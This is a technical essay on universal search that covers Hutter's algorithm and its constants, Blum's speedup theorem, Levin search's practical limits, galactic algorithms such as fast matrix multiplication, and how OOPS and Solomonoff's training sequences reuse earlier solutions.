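Hutter's algorithm relies on every proof it finds. If the formal system were inconsistent, it would contain a proof of every statement, including the statement that some worthless program is correct and fast. Process C could then run that program and print a wrong answer. A proof that the algorithm is always correct would therefore show that the formal system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If we trust the system, we can still argue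 from outside it that the algorithm is correct, as Hutter does, but process A can never find that argument among its proofs.

### From 5 to 1 + ε

The 2002 paper notes that giving C a larger share of the machine brings the factor of 5 down to 4 + ε, for any positive ε. If A and B get 1% each, the factor is 4/0.98, or about 4.08, but c_p and d_p become ten times larger. In general, the constants grow in proportion to 1/ε. Hutter wrote that he could not reduce the factor further.

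Schmidhuber soon reported a better factor, as low as 1 + ε, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, citing a 2002 personal communication from Hutter. Schmidhuber repeats the figure in *The New AI*, but neither paper gives a proof.

The figure is correct, and it can be proved with a small change to process C. The loss in Hutter's version comes from C restarting programs in longer and longer periods. Suppose C instead runs its current program without interruption and tracks how many more steps the program could need, which is its time bound minus the steps already taken. C switches to another program only if B reports a bound lower than this remainder.

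When B finishes computing t_p(x), there are two possibilities. If t_p(x) is lower than the remainder, C switches to p and the remainder becomes t_p(x). If not, the remainder was already t_p(x) or less. After that, each step C takes reduces the remainder by one, and each switch reduces it further. C therefore finishes within t_p(x) more steps, and the total time is at most

T_B + t_p(x) / (C's share of the machine)

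With Hutter's original share of 80%, the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. With 98% it is about 1.02, and it approaches 1 as the shares of A and B shrink. As before, smaller shares mean that A and B take longer to find the proof and compute the bound. Like Hutter's own analysis, this argument depends on the assumption that switching between processes takes no time.

So the multiplicative constant can be almost as small as anyone likes. All the remaining difficulty lies in c_p and d_p.

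### A claim to have removed the additive constant

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims to have removed the additive constant as well. His algorithm combines the three processes into one loop with a time limit t that doubles each round. In each round, it writes down the first t · 2^(-l(f)) characters of every proof f of at most log₂ t bits. If these characters end in a statement that some program p is correct and has the time bound t_p, the algorithm computes that bound for up to t · 2^(-l(p)-l(t_p)) steps. At the end of the round, it runs the program with the lowest bound for at most t steps.

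Chedid says that this takes at most O(l(f)²) · t_p(x) steps, where f is the proof that leads to the program the algorithm finally uses. The bound has no exponential term. If it were right, a 1,000-bit proof would slow the search by a factor on the order of a million, whereas Hutter's constant contains the factor 2^1001.

The derivation has two errors. Chedid assumes that the loop stops in a round whose time limit T is no larger than t_p(x). But the algorithm can't use a proof until it has written it down in full, which requires T to be at least l(f) · 2^(l(f)). Suppose the shortest proof about any suitable program has 100 bits, and the program it describes takes 1,000 steps. Chedid's formula gives about 10 million steps, multiplied by a modest constant hidden by the O-notation. The loop can't finish writing down the proof until T reaches about 10^32. Computing the time bound involves a similar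 wait. These waits are the c_p and d_p terms of Hutter's theorem, which Chedid's assumption leaves out.

Chedid's other error is to underestimate the time needed to check proofs. A round with time limit t may involve proofs of up to log₂ t bits, but he counts the time for each as only the square of the length of the proof that produced the best program so far. Many of the proofs in a late round are longer than that. Using the greatest length allowed in the round changes the factor from l(f)² to (log₂ t)², which grows with the running time. His argument therefore doesn't establish even a constant multiplicative factor on large inputs.

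A fixed limit on the share of each round spent checking proofs, such as Hutter's 10% for process A, would fix this second error. There would still be a wait for the proof, because a search that tries proofs in order of length has to get through the shorter ones first, and their number roughly doubles with each additional bit of length.

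## How can an algorithm be called fastest when some problems have no fastest algorithm?

In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program, because every program for such a function can be replaced by a much faster one. This result, now called the speedup theorem, is compatible with the optimality theorems for Levin search and Hutter's algorithm. Levin's theorem applies only to problems with a quick verifier, which Blum's functions lack. Hutter's applies only to programs with proofs of correctness, and the faster programs for Blum's functions have no such proofs.

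### The speedup theorem

Take any computable function r, however fast it grows. By Blum's theorem, there is a computable function f such that every program p for f has a faster program q, also for f, with

r(time_q(n)) ≤ time_p(n)

for all but finitely many inputs n.

With r(t) = 2^t, the running time of q is at most the logarithm of the running time of p. If p takes 10^30 steps on some large input, q takes at most about 100. The theorem applies to q as well, so a third program takes at most the logarithm of q's time, and so on.

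This chain must stop on any single input, because every program takes at least one step. Each new program may be slower than its predecessor on finitely many inputs, and the speedups start at larger and larger inputs further along the chain.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft's *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* draws a strange consequence by comparing an extremely fast computer with one that performs a single operation every hundred years. If r exceeds the gap in speed between the two machines, then for every program that computes f on the fast machine, some other program on the slow machine finishes sooner on all sufficiently large inputs.

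Blum also constructed a function that takes an enormous number of steps to compute but does have a nearly fastest program, meaning that no other program computes it much faster.

### Building a function with no fastest program

Hartmanis and Hopcroft first prove the theorem for memory, because a program can reuse the same memory for one simulation after another. The result carries over to time because a computable function of either measure bounds the other, so a large enough speedup in memory guarantees the desired speedup in time.

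The proof starts with a fast-growing sequence defined by h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1. For r(t) = 2^t, the sequence begins 1, 3, 9, 513, and its fifth term has 155 digits.

Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. A procedure then defines f one input at a time, trying to make f differ from every program that uses little memory:

1. On input n, give each program i below n an allowance of h(n − i) memory cells.
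2. Find the lowest-numbered program that halts using less than its allowance, ignoring programs already cancelled.
3. Set f(n) to that program's output plus 1, and cancel the program.
4. If there is no such program, set f(n) = 0.

On input 4, for example, programs 1, 2 and 3 have allowances of 9, 3 and 1 cells. Suppose program 1 needs 40 cells, while program 2 uses 2 cells and outputs 7. The procedure sets f(4) = 8 and cancels program 2, which can't compute f because it gives the wrong answer on input 4.

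The procedure never cancels a program i that computes f. Lower-numbered programs may take precedence over it for a while, but there are finitely many and the procedure cancels each at most once. After the last of these cancellations, program i must use at least h(n − i) cells on every input, or the procedure would cancel it too.

But for every k, some program computes f with at most h(n − k) cells on large inputs. Simulating the low-numbered programs takes the most memory, because they have the largest allowances. Beyond some input v, the procedure never again cancels any of programs 1 to k, so simulating them is unnecessary. The faster program stores a table of f's values up to v, along with the cancellations so far, and beyond v simulates only programs numbered above k. Their allowances are at most h(n − k − 1), which leaves enough room within h(n − k) cells for the overhead of simulation.

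The table shows how these memory bounds compare when r(t) = 2^t. The same sequence appears in each column, delayed by one more input.

| n | h(n − 1) | h(n − 2) | h(n − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 513 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | about 2.7 × 10^154 | 513 | 9 |
| 7 | about 2^(2.7 × 10^154) | about 2.7 × 10^154 | 513 |

Choosing k = i + 1 gives the speedup. Program i needs at least h(n − i) cells, while the faster program needs at most h(n − i − 1), and h(n − i) > r(h(n − i − 1)) by the definition of h.

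The faster programs also get longer. Programs with a larger k skip more simulations, so the stored table must extend to the last input at which the procedure cancels any of programs 1 to k. Since the procedure cancels infinitely many programs in all, these tables grow without limit as k increases.

### Why we can't compute the faster program

The proof shows that a suitable v exists but gives no way to find it. To know that program 3 will never be cancelled, we would have to know how it behaves on all the infinitely many remaining inputs. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) says that newcomers often overlook this and think the proof constructs the faster program.

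The unknown information can be as small as one number. Instead of a table, the program could store how many of programs 1 to k the procedure will ever cancel. It would simulate all k programs until it had counted that many cancellations, then stop simulating the rest. For k = 3 the number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so one of four known programs is both correct and eventually fast. If the stored number is too low, the program drops a simulation it still needs and may give wrong answers, and if it is too high, the program never drops the slow simulations.

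This shorter program is slow on an initial stretch of inputs of unknown length. A program with the full table is fast there too, but its size is unpredictable. Van Emde Boas cites a theorem by Claus-Peter Schnorr that shows we can't avoid both problems. For large enough r, no computable function of the original program's number can bound both the faster program's number and how many inputs it fails to speed up.

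Hartmanis and Hopcroft also show that no computer can list programs for f so that every program for f has a much faster one on the list. If one could, we could combine the list into a single program that runs the listed programs within a small amount of memory and, if none finishes, adds two more cells and tries again. This program would need at most a constant factor more memory than any given program on the list, so the list could not contain a much faster one. The method resembles Levin search, but it needs no verifier because every program on the list is known to be correct.

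This does not rule out a general method for turning each program for f into a faster one, though Blum at first thought it did. Such a method could generate an endless list of faster and faster programs, and we could combine them as before. But the method would then turn the combined program into a faster one that need not be on the list, so there is no contradiction. Blum acknowledged the mistake in 1971 and proved by a different argument that, for sufficiently large speedups, no such method exists.

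He also showed that a method can exist if the faster program may give finitely many wrong answers. The method produces a program that searches for a more efficient one while it runs, and makes only finitely many mistakes before finding it. This is little help to someone who needs every answer to be right, because nobody knows when the mistakes will end.

### Levin search needs a quick verifier

Blum's theorem doesn't contradict Levin's bound. To see why, suppose a verifier checks whether a proposed value y equals f(n), where f has exponential speedup.

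Levin search with this verifier is itself a program for f. By Blum's theorem, some program p for f satisfies

2^(time_p(n)) ≤ time of Levin search ≤ 2^(l(p)) · (time_p(n) + v(n))

on all large inputs, where v(n) is the time the verifier takes to check p's answer. If p is 100 bits long and computes f(n) in 1,000 steps, v(n) must be at least 2^900 − 1,000 steps. Checking the answer therefore takes vastly longer than computing it from scratch with p.

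So no verifier for f can be fast compared with every program that computes f. We could build a faster verifier by running p and comparing its output with y, but the same argument would apply to that verifier. The search problems in Levin's theorem come with a fixed verifier that runs in polynomial time, and the theorem establishes optimality only relative to the time taken to run that verifier.

### Hutter's algorithm ignores programs without proofs

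Hutter's algorithm needs no verifier, so a different argument is required. Let M be Hutter's algorithm with some program for f as its specification, where f again has exponential speedup. If the formal system is sound, M computes f, so Blum's theorem supplies a program p for f with

2^(time_p(n)) ≤ time_M(n)

on all large inputs.

Suppose the system can prove both that p is correct and that it has some time bound. Hutter's theorem then limits how much slower M can be than that bound. As the previous section explained, p's own running time is always a provable bound, and with it the theorem gives

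time_M(n) ≤ (5 + d_p) · time_p(n) + c_p

Together the two inequalities imply that 2^(time_p(n)) is at most a fixed multiple of time_p(n) plus a fixed number. Even if 5 + d_p were 2^100 and c_p were 2^1000, this would be false whenever p took more than 1,000 steps. Every program for f needs more and more memory, so its number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed number. This is a contradiction, so one of the two proofs can't exist. The time bound can always be proved, so the missing proof must be the one that p is correct.

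The construction of f suggests why this proof may not exist. A program with a stored table is correct only if none of the programs it leaves out would have been cancelled later. This claim covers infinitely many inputs, and it can be true without being provable in a given formal system.

Hutter says his algorithm avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs without a correctness proof. This restriction also explains why an optimum exists. A computer can list all the provably correct programs by going through the proofs, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft's argument shows that no such list can contain, for every program for f, another that is much faster.

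If we somehow knew that p was correct, we could add this fact to the formal system as an axiom. Hutter's algorithm would then match p up to constants, but by Blum's theorem there would be an even faster program whose correctness the enlarged system couldn't prove.

Van Emde Boas recounts Kurt Gödel's 1936 observation that adding axioms to a theory can also give some of its old theorems much shorter proofs. For Hutter's algorithm, a shorter proof about p would reduce the constant c_p. Gödel's speedup has a simpler cause than Blum's and isn't a special case of it, despite the similar name.

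### Speedup in ordinary problems

Blum's functions are artificial, since the procedure that defines them is designed only to rule out fast programs. Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that an interesting mathematical theory would have this kind of speedup on nearly all inputs, and knew of no such result. Weaker forms of speedup do occur in ordinary problems.

Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices using 7 multiplications of entries instead of the usual 8. Splitting two n × n matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly takes on the order of n^2.81 operations, where 2.81 is approximately log₂ 7. The method is bilinear, meaning each of its multiplications multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other.

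The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that, for every positive ε, some algorithm multiplies two n × n matrices in O(n^(ω+ε)) operations. The algorithm may differ for each ε. *Fast Multipoint-Evaluation of Bivariate Polynomials* notes that bilinear algorithms are enough to get this close to ω. But *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication* (Coppersmith and Winograd, 1982) showed that for any bilinear algorithm there is a better one, so no single one reaches ω.

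These gains can be far smaller than in Blum's theorem. Going from n^2.81 to n^2.80, with the same constant factor, saves a factor of n^0.01, which reaches 10 only when n is 10^100.

The result concerns one fixed bilinear scheme applied repeatedly. A program that switches to better schemes as the tables grow can still have exponent ω, and Hutter's algorithm does this automatically. Each scheme can be proved correct by expanding a finite set of formulas, and its time bound is easy to compute. On large enough tables, Hutter's algorithm therefore takes at most about five times as long as the bound for any given scheme. Since there are schemes with exponents as close to ω as we like, Hutter's algorithm takes O(n^(ω+ε)) operations for every positive ε.

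A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment of values to its variables, such as "a or not a". A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so recognizing tautologies means recognizing unsatisfiable formulas, on which Levin search never halts.

Nobody knows whether there is an optimal algorithm for recognizing tautologies, even if "optimal" allows it to be polynomially slower than other algorithms and to take polynomial time to read the formula. Proving that there isn't one would show that P is not equal to NP, because if P = NP, some program recognizes tautologies in polynomial time, which would be optimal in this sense.

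An optimal algorithm would exist if there were a best proof system for tautologies. A proof system is a program that quickly checks proposed proofs that a formula is a tautology. A system S is best if, for every other system, some polynomial-time program translates that system's proofs into proofs in S. The record of a correct program's run on a tautology can serve as a proof in a system that checks such records. We could therefore run any correct program and translate its record into a proof in S. Levin search for proofs in S would be at most a constant factor slower than this, and so at most polynomially slower than the original program. No one knows whether a best system exists.

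A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. One problem is to decide whether a pattern describes every possible string, when patterns may include a squaring operator, which matches a pattern twice in a row. According to van Emde Boas, every program for this problem uses an exponential amount of memory on some infinite family of patterns that another program can handle with only a logarithmic amount.

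The proof builds an artificial set of strings of the form x#w, where x is the number of a program. The string x#w belongs to the set if program x, run on that string, either exceeds a memory limit or answers "no". Suppose program y correctly decides membership in this set. If it stayed within the limit on a string y#w, the string would be in the set exactly when program y answered "no", so y would be wrong. Program y must therefore exceed the limit on every string that begins with y#, and all of those strings belong to the set. A second program can answer "yes" as soon as it sees that a string begins with y#. Translating these strings into regular expressions extends the speedup to the original problem.

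### Levin's ten-times question

Search problems can't have speedups this large, even on an infinite subset of inputs, because Levin search is within a constant factor of every program on every input. But the constant depends on the program, and nobody knows how large it has to be. In his 2021 talk, Levin asked whether every algorithm for 3-coloring can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether there is a "perfect" algorithm that can't. 3-coloring is the problem of assigning one of three colors to each point of a network so that connected points have different colors, and all other search problems reduce to it.

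Levin's theorem allows an endless series of tenfold speedups, provided each one lengthens the program by at least about 3.3 bits on average. Suppose program p_k is 10^k times faster than Levin search on some infinite set of networks. Levin search is at most 2^(l(p_k)) times slower than p_k, so p_k must be at least k · log₂ 10 bits long, or about 3.3k bits.

The phrase "on some infinite set" sets a high standard for a perfect algorithm, because a program that is useless on most networks could still be very fast on one infinite family of them. A perfect algorithm would have to come within a factor of ten of every such program on all but finitely many networks in that program's family, without being given the network's family as input.

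The linear speedup theorem is a separate issue from problems that have no fastest algorithm. It shows that enlarging a Turing machine's alphabet can make the machine faster by any constant factor. For example, if a machine's memory cells each hold 0 or 1, a new machine can pack ten of them into one cell that holds any of 1,024 symbols. The new machine takes fewer steps, but each step handles more information. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* states an early version of the theorem, in which multiplying a time limit by a positive constant doesn't change which sequences a machine can compute within that limit.

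Levin considers speedups fake if they come from enlarging the machine's alphabet. He wants a definition of time that excludes them, along with any speedup gained by skipping the final check of the answer. Hutter avoids the alphabet problem by measuring every program on one fixed universal machine, whose alphabet a program can't enlarge.

Levin doubts most people's assumption that the constants in optimal search must be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove Fermat's theorem, which suggests to him that they contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Such a method would need a very concise programming language, because every unnecessary bit in a program doubles the search time. Levin suspects that our brains have such a language, because people largely agree about which ideas are neat or cumbersome, but he admits that this is only a feeling.

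## How large are the constants, and can such algorithms ever be practical?

The constants are far too large for all but very short programs. In a year, Levin search on one of today's largest computers can find programs of up to about 65 bits, or eight characters of text. Hutter's algorithm may need more than 10^308 steps to find a proof of just 1,000 bits. Faster hardware helps little, because doubling a computer's speed adds only one bit to the length of the programs that Levin search can find in a given time.

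### The constants in numbers

Levin search slows down a program of l(p) bits by a factor of up to 2^(l(p)). The table applies this factor to a program that needs a million steps, including the check of its answer, on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers. Run alone, the program would finish in a trillionth of a second.

| Program length | Equivalent in text | Slowdown factor | Bound on search time |
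|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 4 characters | 1.1 × 10^9 | 0.001 seconds |
| 100 bits | 13 characters | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |
| 500 bits | 63 characters | 3.3 × 10^150 | 10^131 years |

Even 63 characters is less than a full line of code in most programming languages.

The 65-bit figure comes from the same arithmetic. In a year the machine performs about 3 × 10^25 steps, or 2^85. A program that needs a million steps, or about 2^20, uses 20 of those 85 bits, which leaves 65 for its length. A thousand such machines working together would add 10 more bits.

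For Hutter's algorithm, the formula for the additive constant c_p contains an O-term of unknown size. If its hidden constant is 1, a 1,000-bit proof gives

c_p = 40 · 2^1001 · 1,000² ≈ 8.6 × 10^308 steps

A 100-bit proof would still require about 10^36 steps, or 32 billion years on the same machine. Real proofs would be much longer than either. The other constant, d_p, is about 5.7 × 10^46 for a 100-bit program with a 50-bit time bound.

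Suppose Hutter's algorithm starts multiplying two n × n matrices with the schoolbook method, and finding a proof about a faster method takes close to 8.6 × 10^308 steps. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, so it finishes before the proof is found unless n is greater than about 7.5 × 10^102. A matrix of that size has more than 10^205 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. For any smaller matrices, the algorithm runs the schoolbook method at a fraction of the machine's speed.

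Hutter suggested two ways to reduce his constants. The first is to replace the brute-force list of proofs with a better theorem prover. The second, which he called more speculative, is to use holographic proofs, a format that sometimes allows exponentially faster checking. He wrote that this would reduce the constants to their logarithms, in this case from 10^308 to about 1,000.

Faster checking can't achieve this by itself. In the example, checking accounts for only the factor of 1,000², while 2^1001 is the number of candidate proofs. Even if each check took a single step, c_p would still be almost 10^303. The first suggestion is more promising because only a method that skips most of the candidates could remove the exponential factor.

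### What physics allows

In his paper on OOPS, Schmidhuber estimated how far any computer could take this kind of search. He started from Bremermann's limit, a theoretical maximum of about 10^51 operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. At that limit, a computer with the mass of the sun could perform about 2 × 10^81 operations a second. He concluded that it might find an additional 200-bit program in a minute, if that program took 10^20 steps to run. The 200 bits include only new code, because OOPS can build on programs it has already stored.

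Searching for a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps takes about 2^200 · 10^20, or 1.6 × 10^80, steps, which this computer could complete in less than a tenth of a second. Searching for a 300-bit program with the same running time would take 2^100 times as long, or about 3 × 10^21 years.

Schmidhuber wrote that such programs would stay out of reach for centuries, because the speed of light limits how quickly anyone could gather more mass. This understates the difficulty, since finding one within a hundred years would take a computer with the mass of about 3 × 10^19 suns, roughly a hundred million times the number of stars in the Milky Way.

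Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." In 2002 he assumed that computers would become about 1,000 times faster per unit of cost each decade. Even at that rate, the search could reach programs only 10 bits longer each decade. Going from 10^18 to 10^51 operations a second would add about 110 bits.

### The programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, and so does the constant. If a new language makes the solution 10 bits shorter, Levin search finds it about 1,000 (2^10) times faster.

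Levin's theorem holds for every universal language because a program in one language can run in another through an interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, switching languages lengthens a program by at most 1,000 bits. This limit is fixed, so the search remains asymptotically optimal, but it could become 2^1000 times slower.

Schmidhuber considered a sequence of seven instructions, in a language of 73, that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. If all instructions are equally likely, the sequence has probability (1/73)^7, or about 9 × 10^(-14). Removing all but seven instructions from the language raises this to (1/7)^7, or about 1.2 × 10^(-6). The search becomes about 13 million times faster, as if the program were 24 bits shorter. But choosing those seven requires hindsight, and the smaller language is no longer universal.

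A designer who has a good guess about which program will solve the problem can build it into the code without giving up universality. The single bit 0 stands for the favored program, and every program in the old code gets a 1 in front. The new code is still prefix-free. If the guess is right, a 40-bit solution becomes a 1-bit solution and the search is up to 2^39 times faster. If it's wrong, every other program is one bit longer, so the search takes at most twice as long. Finding a good guess is the hard part, and OOPS is meant to get such guesses from tasks it has already solved.

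### Levin's case for small constants

Levin infers from human problem solving that the constants need not be enormous. He points out that insects also solve very complex problems efficiently, but evolution trained their ancestors on those problems for a very long time. Humans can solve problems that their ancestors never faced, such as predicting the Higgs boson. Because brains are slow, the methods people use for this can't waste much time.

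Suppose a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which is only a guess, and a mathematician works on one problem for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. That allows 10^24 operations, or about 2^80. If the brain used something like Levin search, the length of the successful program plus the logarithm of its running time could be at most 80 bits. A hundred-page proof would therefore need an extremely short description in whatever language the brain uses, which is why Levin emphasizes a language that wastes no bits.

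However, mathematicians don't start from scratch. Levin himself describes their achievements as the collective work of many minds that have read a huge number of papers. Suppose a proof needs 100 ideas of 50 bits each. Finding them all in one search could take about 2^5000 attempts. If each idea can be tested and published before the next search begins, 100 searches of 2^50 attempts each are enough, or about 10^17 attempts in total. Human success could therefore come from dividing problems into small steps and storing the results, even if the constant for any single large search is enormous.

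Levin anticipated part of this objection in 2021, when he pointed out that computers could easily search all the papers too, yet many problems that people solve were still beyond them. That is less true now. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 mathematical problems and released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, three of which it later withdrew. The model used an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution found. This supports Levin's belief that practical methods of guessing exist. But language models learn from human writing, so, as with human mathematics, we can't tell from this result whether the success comes from a good general method or from accumulated knowledge.

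Neither kind of evidence shows that the method is universal in the sense of Levin's theorem, which covers every search problem, including those that people and models fail to solve. Nobody knows how much faster the best programs for those unsolved problems would be.

### Galactic algorithms

Universal search is an extreme case of a common problem in computer science. Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term "galactic algorithm" for an algorithm with the best known asymptotic speed that nobody uses. Some galactic algorithms are faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur on Earth. Others are so complicated that a small gain wouldn't justify the effort of programming them.

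Matrix multiplication shows how to find the crossover point, the input size at which one method overtakes another. Strassen's method saves one of the 8 block multiplications, but it needs 18 block additions instead of 4. For n = 16, the schoolbook method takes 16² · 31 = 7,936 operations on individual numbers. Applying Strassen's method once, then multiplying the 8 × 8 blocks by the schoolbook method, takes

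7 · 960 + 18 · 64 = 7,872 operations

This is already slightly fewer. For n = 8, the schoolbook method still uses fewer operations, 960 compared with 1,072. A good program should therefore stop splitting once it reaches 8 × 8 blocks.

| n | Schoolbook | Strassen down to single numbers | Strassen down to 8 × 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7,936 | 15,271 | 7,872 |
| 512 | 268 million | 281 million | 157 million |
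| 1,024 | 2.15 billion | 1.97 billion | 1.10 billion |

Changing when the splitting stops moves the crossover from somewhere between 512 and 1,024 down to 16. Real programs usually switch at sizes above 16, because these counts omit the time spent moving data through memory. Hutter wrote in 2002 that the constant in Strassen's method was so large that the cubic method was faster at every practical size. This was too pessimistic, and programmers do use Strassen's method.

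The methods with the best exponents are still galactic. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. In October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) have since given their own versions of the proof, which extend it to every field (every number system with the usual four operations).

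OpenAI's argument shows that fast methods exist without constructing one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it doesn't give a table size at which such a method would be competitive. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit algorithm, but calls it galactic because its constants are enormous. In its basic step, c multiplications of polynomials yield c + 2 products. For each c, the method can get as close as we like to the exponent

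(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is about 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000. As c grows, the exponent falls, but each step gains less, so the algorithm has to combine more steps before the gain outweighs its overhead.

Pass doesn't give a value for the constant, but we can calculate how small it would have to be to beat Strassen's method. With n = 2^20, or about a million rows, Strassen's method with 8 × 8 blocks takes about 3.1 × 10^17 operations, while n^2.25 is about 3.5 × 10^13. A method that takes k · n^2.25 operations would therefore use fewer operations at this size only if k were below about 8,900.

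OpenAI now also claims that the exponent can't go below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company released a 111-page preprint on 24 November 2026 with a partial machine-checked proof. The Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the claimed lower bound as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. It adds that the machine-checked part covers only methods without division, and that nobody had announced an independent review. If the claim holds, no program that uses only arithmetic on the entries can achieve the n² log n time that Hutter imagined.

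Integer multiplication has an even more distant crossover. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two n-bit numbers in O(n log n log log n) steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven later reduced this to O(n log n), using a Fourier transform in 1,729 dimensions. This removes a factor of log log n, which is only about 5.3 for numbers with a trillion bits (taking logarithms to base 2). If the new method's constant were 10 times larger than the old one's, it would be faster only when log log n exceeded 10, on numbers with more than 2^1024, or about 10^308, bits. Harvey and van der Hoeven hope that refinements could make it practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a slightly better bound than n log n, but thezvi notes that this result isn't practical either.

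### Can better hardware rescue universal search?

Better hardware has made at least one galactic algorithm practical. Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data, in his doctoral work at MIT around 1960. The sender adds extra bits so that certain small groups of bits each have an even number of 1s. If noise flips a bit, some groups will have an odd number, and the receiver repeatedly revises its estimates of the bits until every group has an even number again. This decoding took too much computation for the hardware of the time, and engineers largely ignored the codes. Interest returned after 1993, when the similar turbo codes performed very well. Researchers rediscovered Gallager's codes in 1996, and many communication systems now use them.

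Like Gallager's codes, Levin search is completely specified, fits in a few lines of code and divides easily among many computers, since each program can run independently. But a round of decoding in Gallager's codes takes work roughly proportional to the length of the message, because each group contains only a few bits. Once computers were fast enough for short messages, longer ones needed only moderately more speed. In Levin search, by contrast, each additional bit in the solution doubles the work.

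Claude Shannon's earlier random codes are a closer comparison. Shannon assigned a random code word to every possible message, and the receiver had to find the code word closest to what arrived. Messages of 1,000 bits require 2^1000 code words, so hardware will never make this search practical. But Shannon used these codes to prove how much information a noisy channel could carry, and engineers spent decades designing practical codes that come close to that limit.

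Universal search could be useful as a model for methods that give up some generality. Hutter notes that Levin search has solved some rather difficult machine learning problems when "handled with care". Schmidhuber describes several of these applications as nonuniversal variants, which search a limited set of programs and so avoid most of the slowdown.

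## How does OOPS reuse earlier solutions?

OOPS solves a series of tasks in order and stores each successful program in memory that later programs can read but not change. On a new task, it spends half its time on extensions of the latest successful program and half on fresh programs. Both kinds can call a stored program, or copy and edit it. If a new program can reuse stored code for most of the task, it can be short, and Levin search finds short programs quickly.

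### Training sequences and conceptual jump size

The idea of leading a universal search from easy problems to hard ones goes back to Solomonoff. His machine starts with a probability distribution over programs and a very simple problem. It uses the solution to that problem to update the distribution, which helps it search for a solution to a harder one. The ordered series of problems is a training sequence, and *Abstracts of Selected Publications* calls the design "The Baby Machine".

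The trainer has to judge which problem the machine can solve next. Early in training this is a simple calculation, because the trainer knows a solution to each problem. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, divides the time needed to test that solution by the probability the machine currently assigns to it. The result, which he called the conceptual jump size, is an upper bound on the search time, apart from a small factor for the search schedule, because the machine may find a better solution first. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, quotes him as saying that the name came from an analogy with human problem solving.

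One of Solomonoff's examples is a machine that learns arithmetic notation from cases such as "35, 41, +", with the answer 76. Its language has seven symbols, three for the parts of the input and four for the operations Add, Sub, Mul and Div. The solution "first input, second input, Add" has probability 1/7³, or 1/343, so the conceptual jump size is the time of 343 tests. After many examples, the machine gives the first two symbols a probability close to 1, and the jump size falls to about 7 tests. Once it also learns that a plus sign goes with Add, the jump size falls to about 1 test.

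On harder problems, a better distribution saves far more time. If a test takes a microsecond and the solution has probability 10^(-16), the jump size is 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine can use regularities in its earlier solutions to halve the new solution's code length, the probability rises to 10^(-8) and the jump size falls to 100 seconds.

In his working notes *LevinSearch79*, Solomonoff (1979) wanted each new algorithm to be about 10 bits away from the previous one, so that finding it would require only about 1,000 tests. He thought a large body of data would usually be impossible to handle unless someone divided it into parts and put them in a helpful order. To design such an order, a trainer can start with a hard problem whose solution they know, break the solution into simpler functions, and invent a problem for each. The trainer repeats this until only the basic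 instructions of the language remain, then presents the problems in reverse order.

One objection is that a machine trained this way learns only what its trainer already knows. In her notes, Grace Solomonoff suggests running short searches on all available data and building a training sequence from any regularities they find, but concedes that this would be very slow. Optimization problems partly avoid the objection, because the trainer can set them without knowing the solutions. In Schmidhuber's example, each task in a series is to beat the best solution so far by at least 1%.

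Solomonoff's design needs a separate procedure for updating the distribution after each problem. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) presents a later design of this kind, whose updates adjust the probabilities of grammar rules and look for frequently used subprograms. OOPS has no such procedure. It stores each successful program unchanged, and the search for the next program must also find how to use the stored ones.

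### Bias-optimality

Schmidhuber's standard for OOPS is bias-optimality. As in the section on Levin search, a search is n-bias-optimal if, within any total time T_max, it solves every problem that has a solution p taking at most P(p) · T_max/n steps to create and test. Here P(p) is the probability assigned to p, which may depend on the problem. If n = 1, the search is called bias-optimal. In Solomonoff's terms, an n-bias-optimal search takes at most n times the conceptual jump size of the easiest solution. For example, if a solution has probability 1/1,000 and takes 50 steps to create and test, its jump size is 50,000 steps, so an 8-bias-optimal search solves the problem within 400,000 steps.

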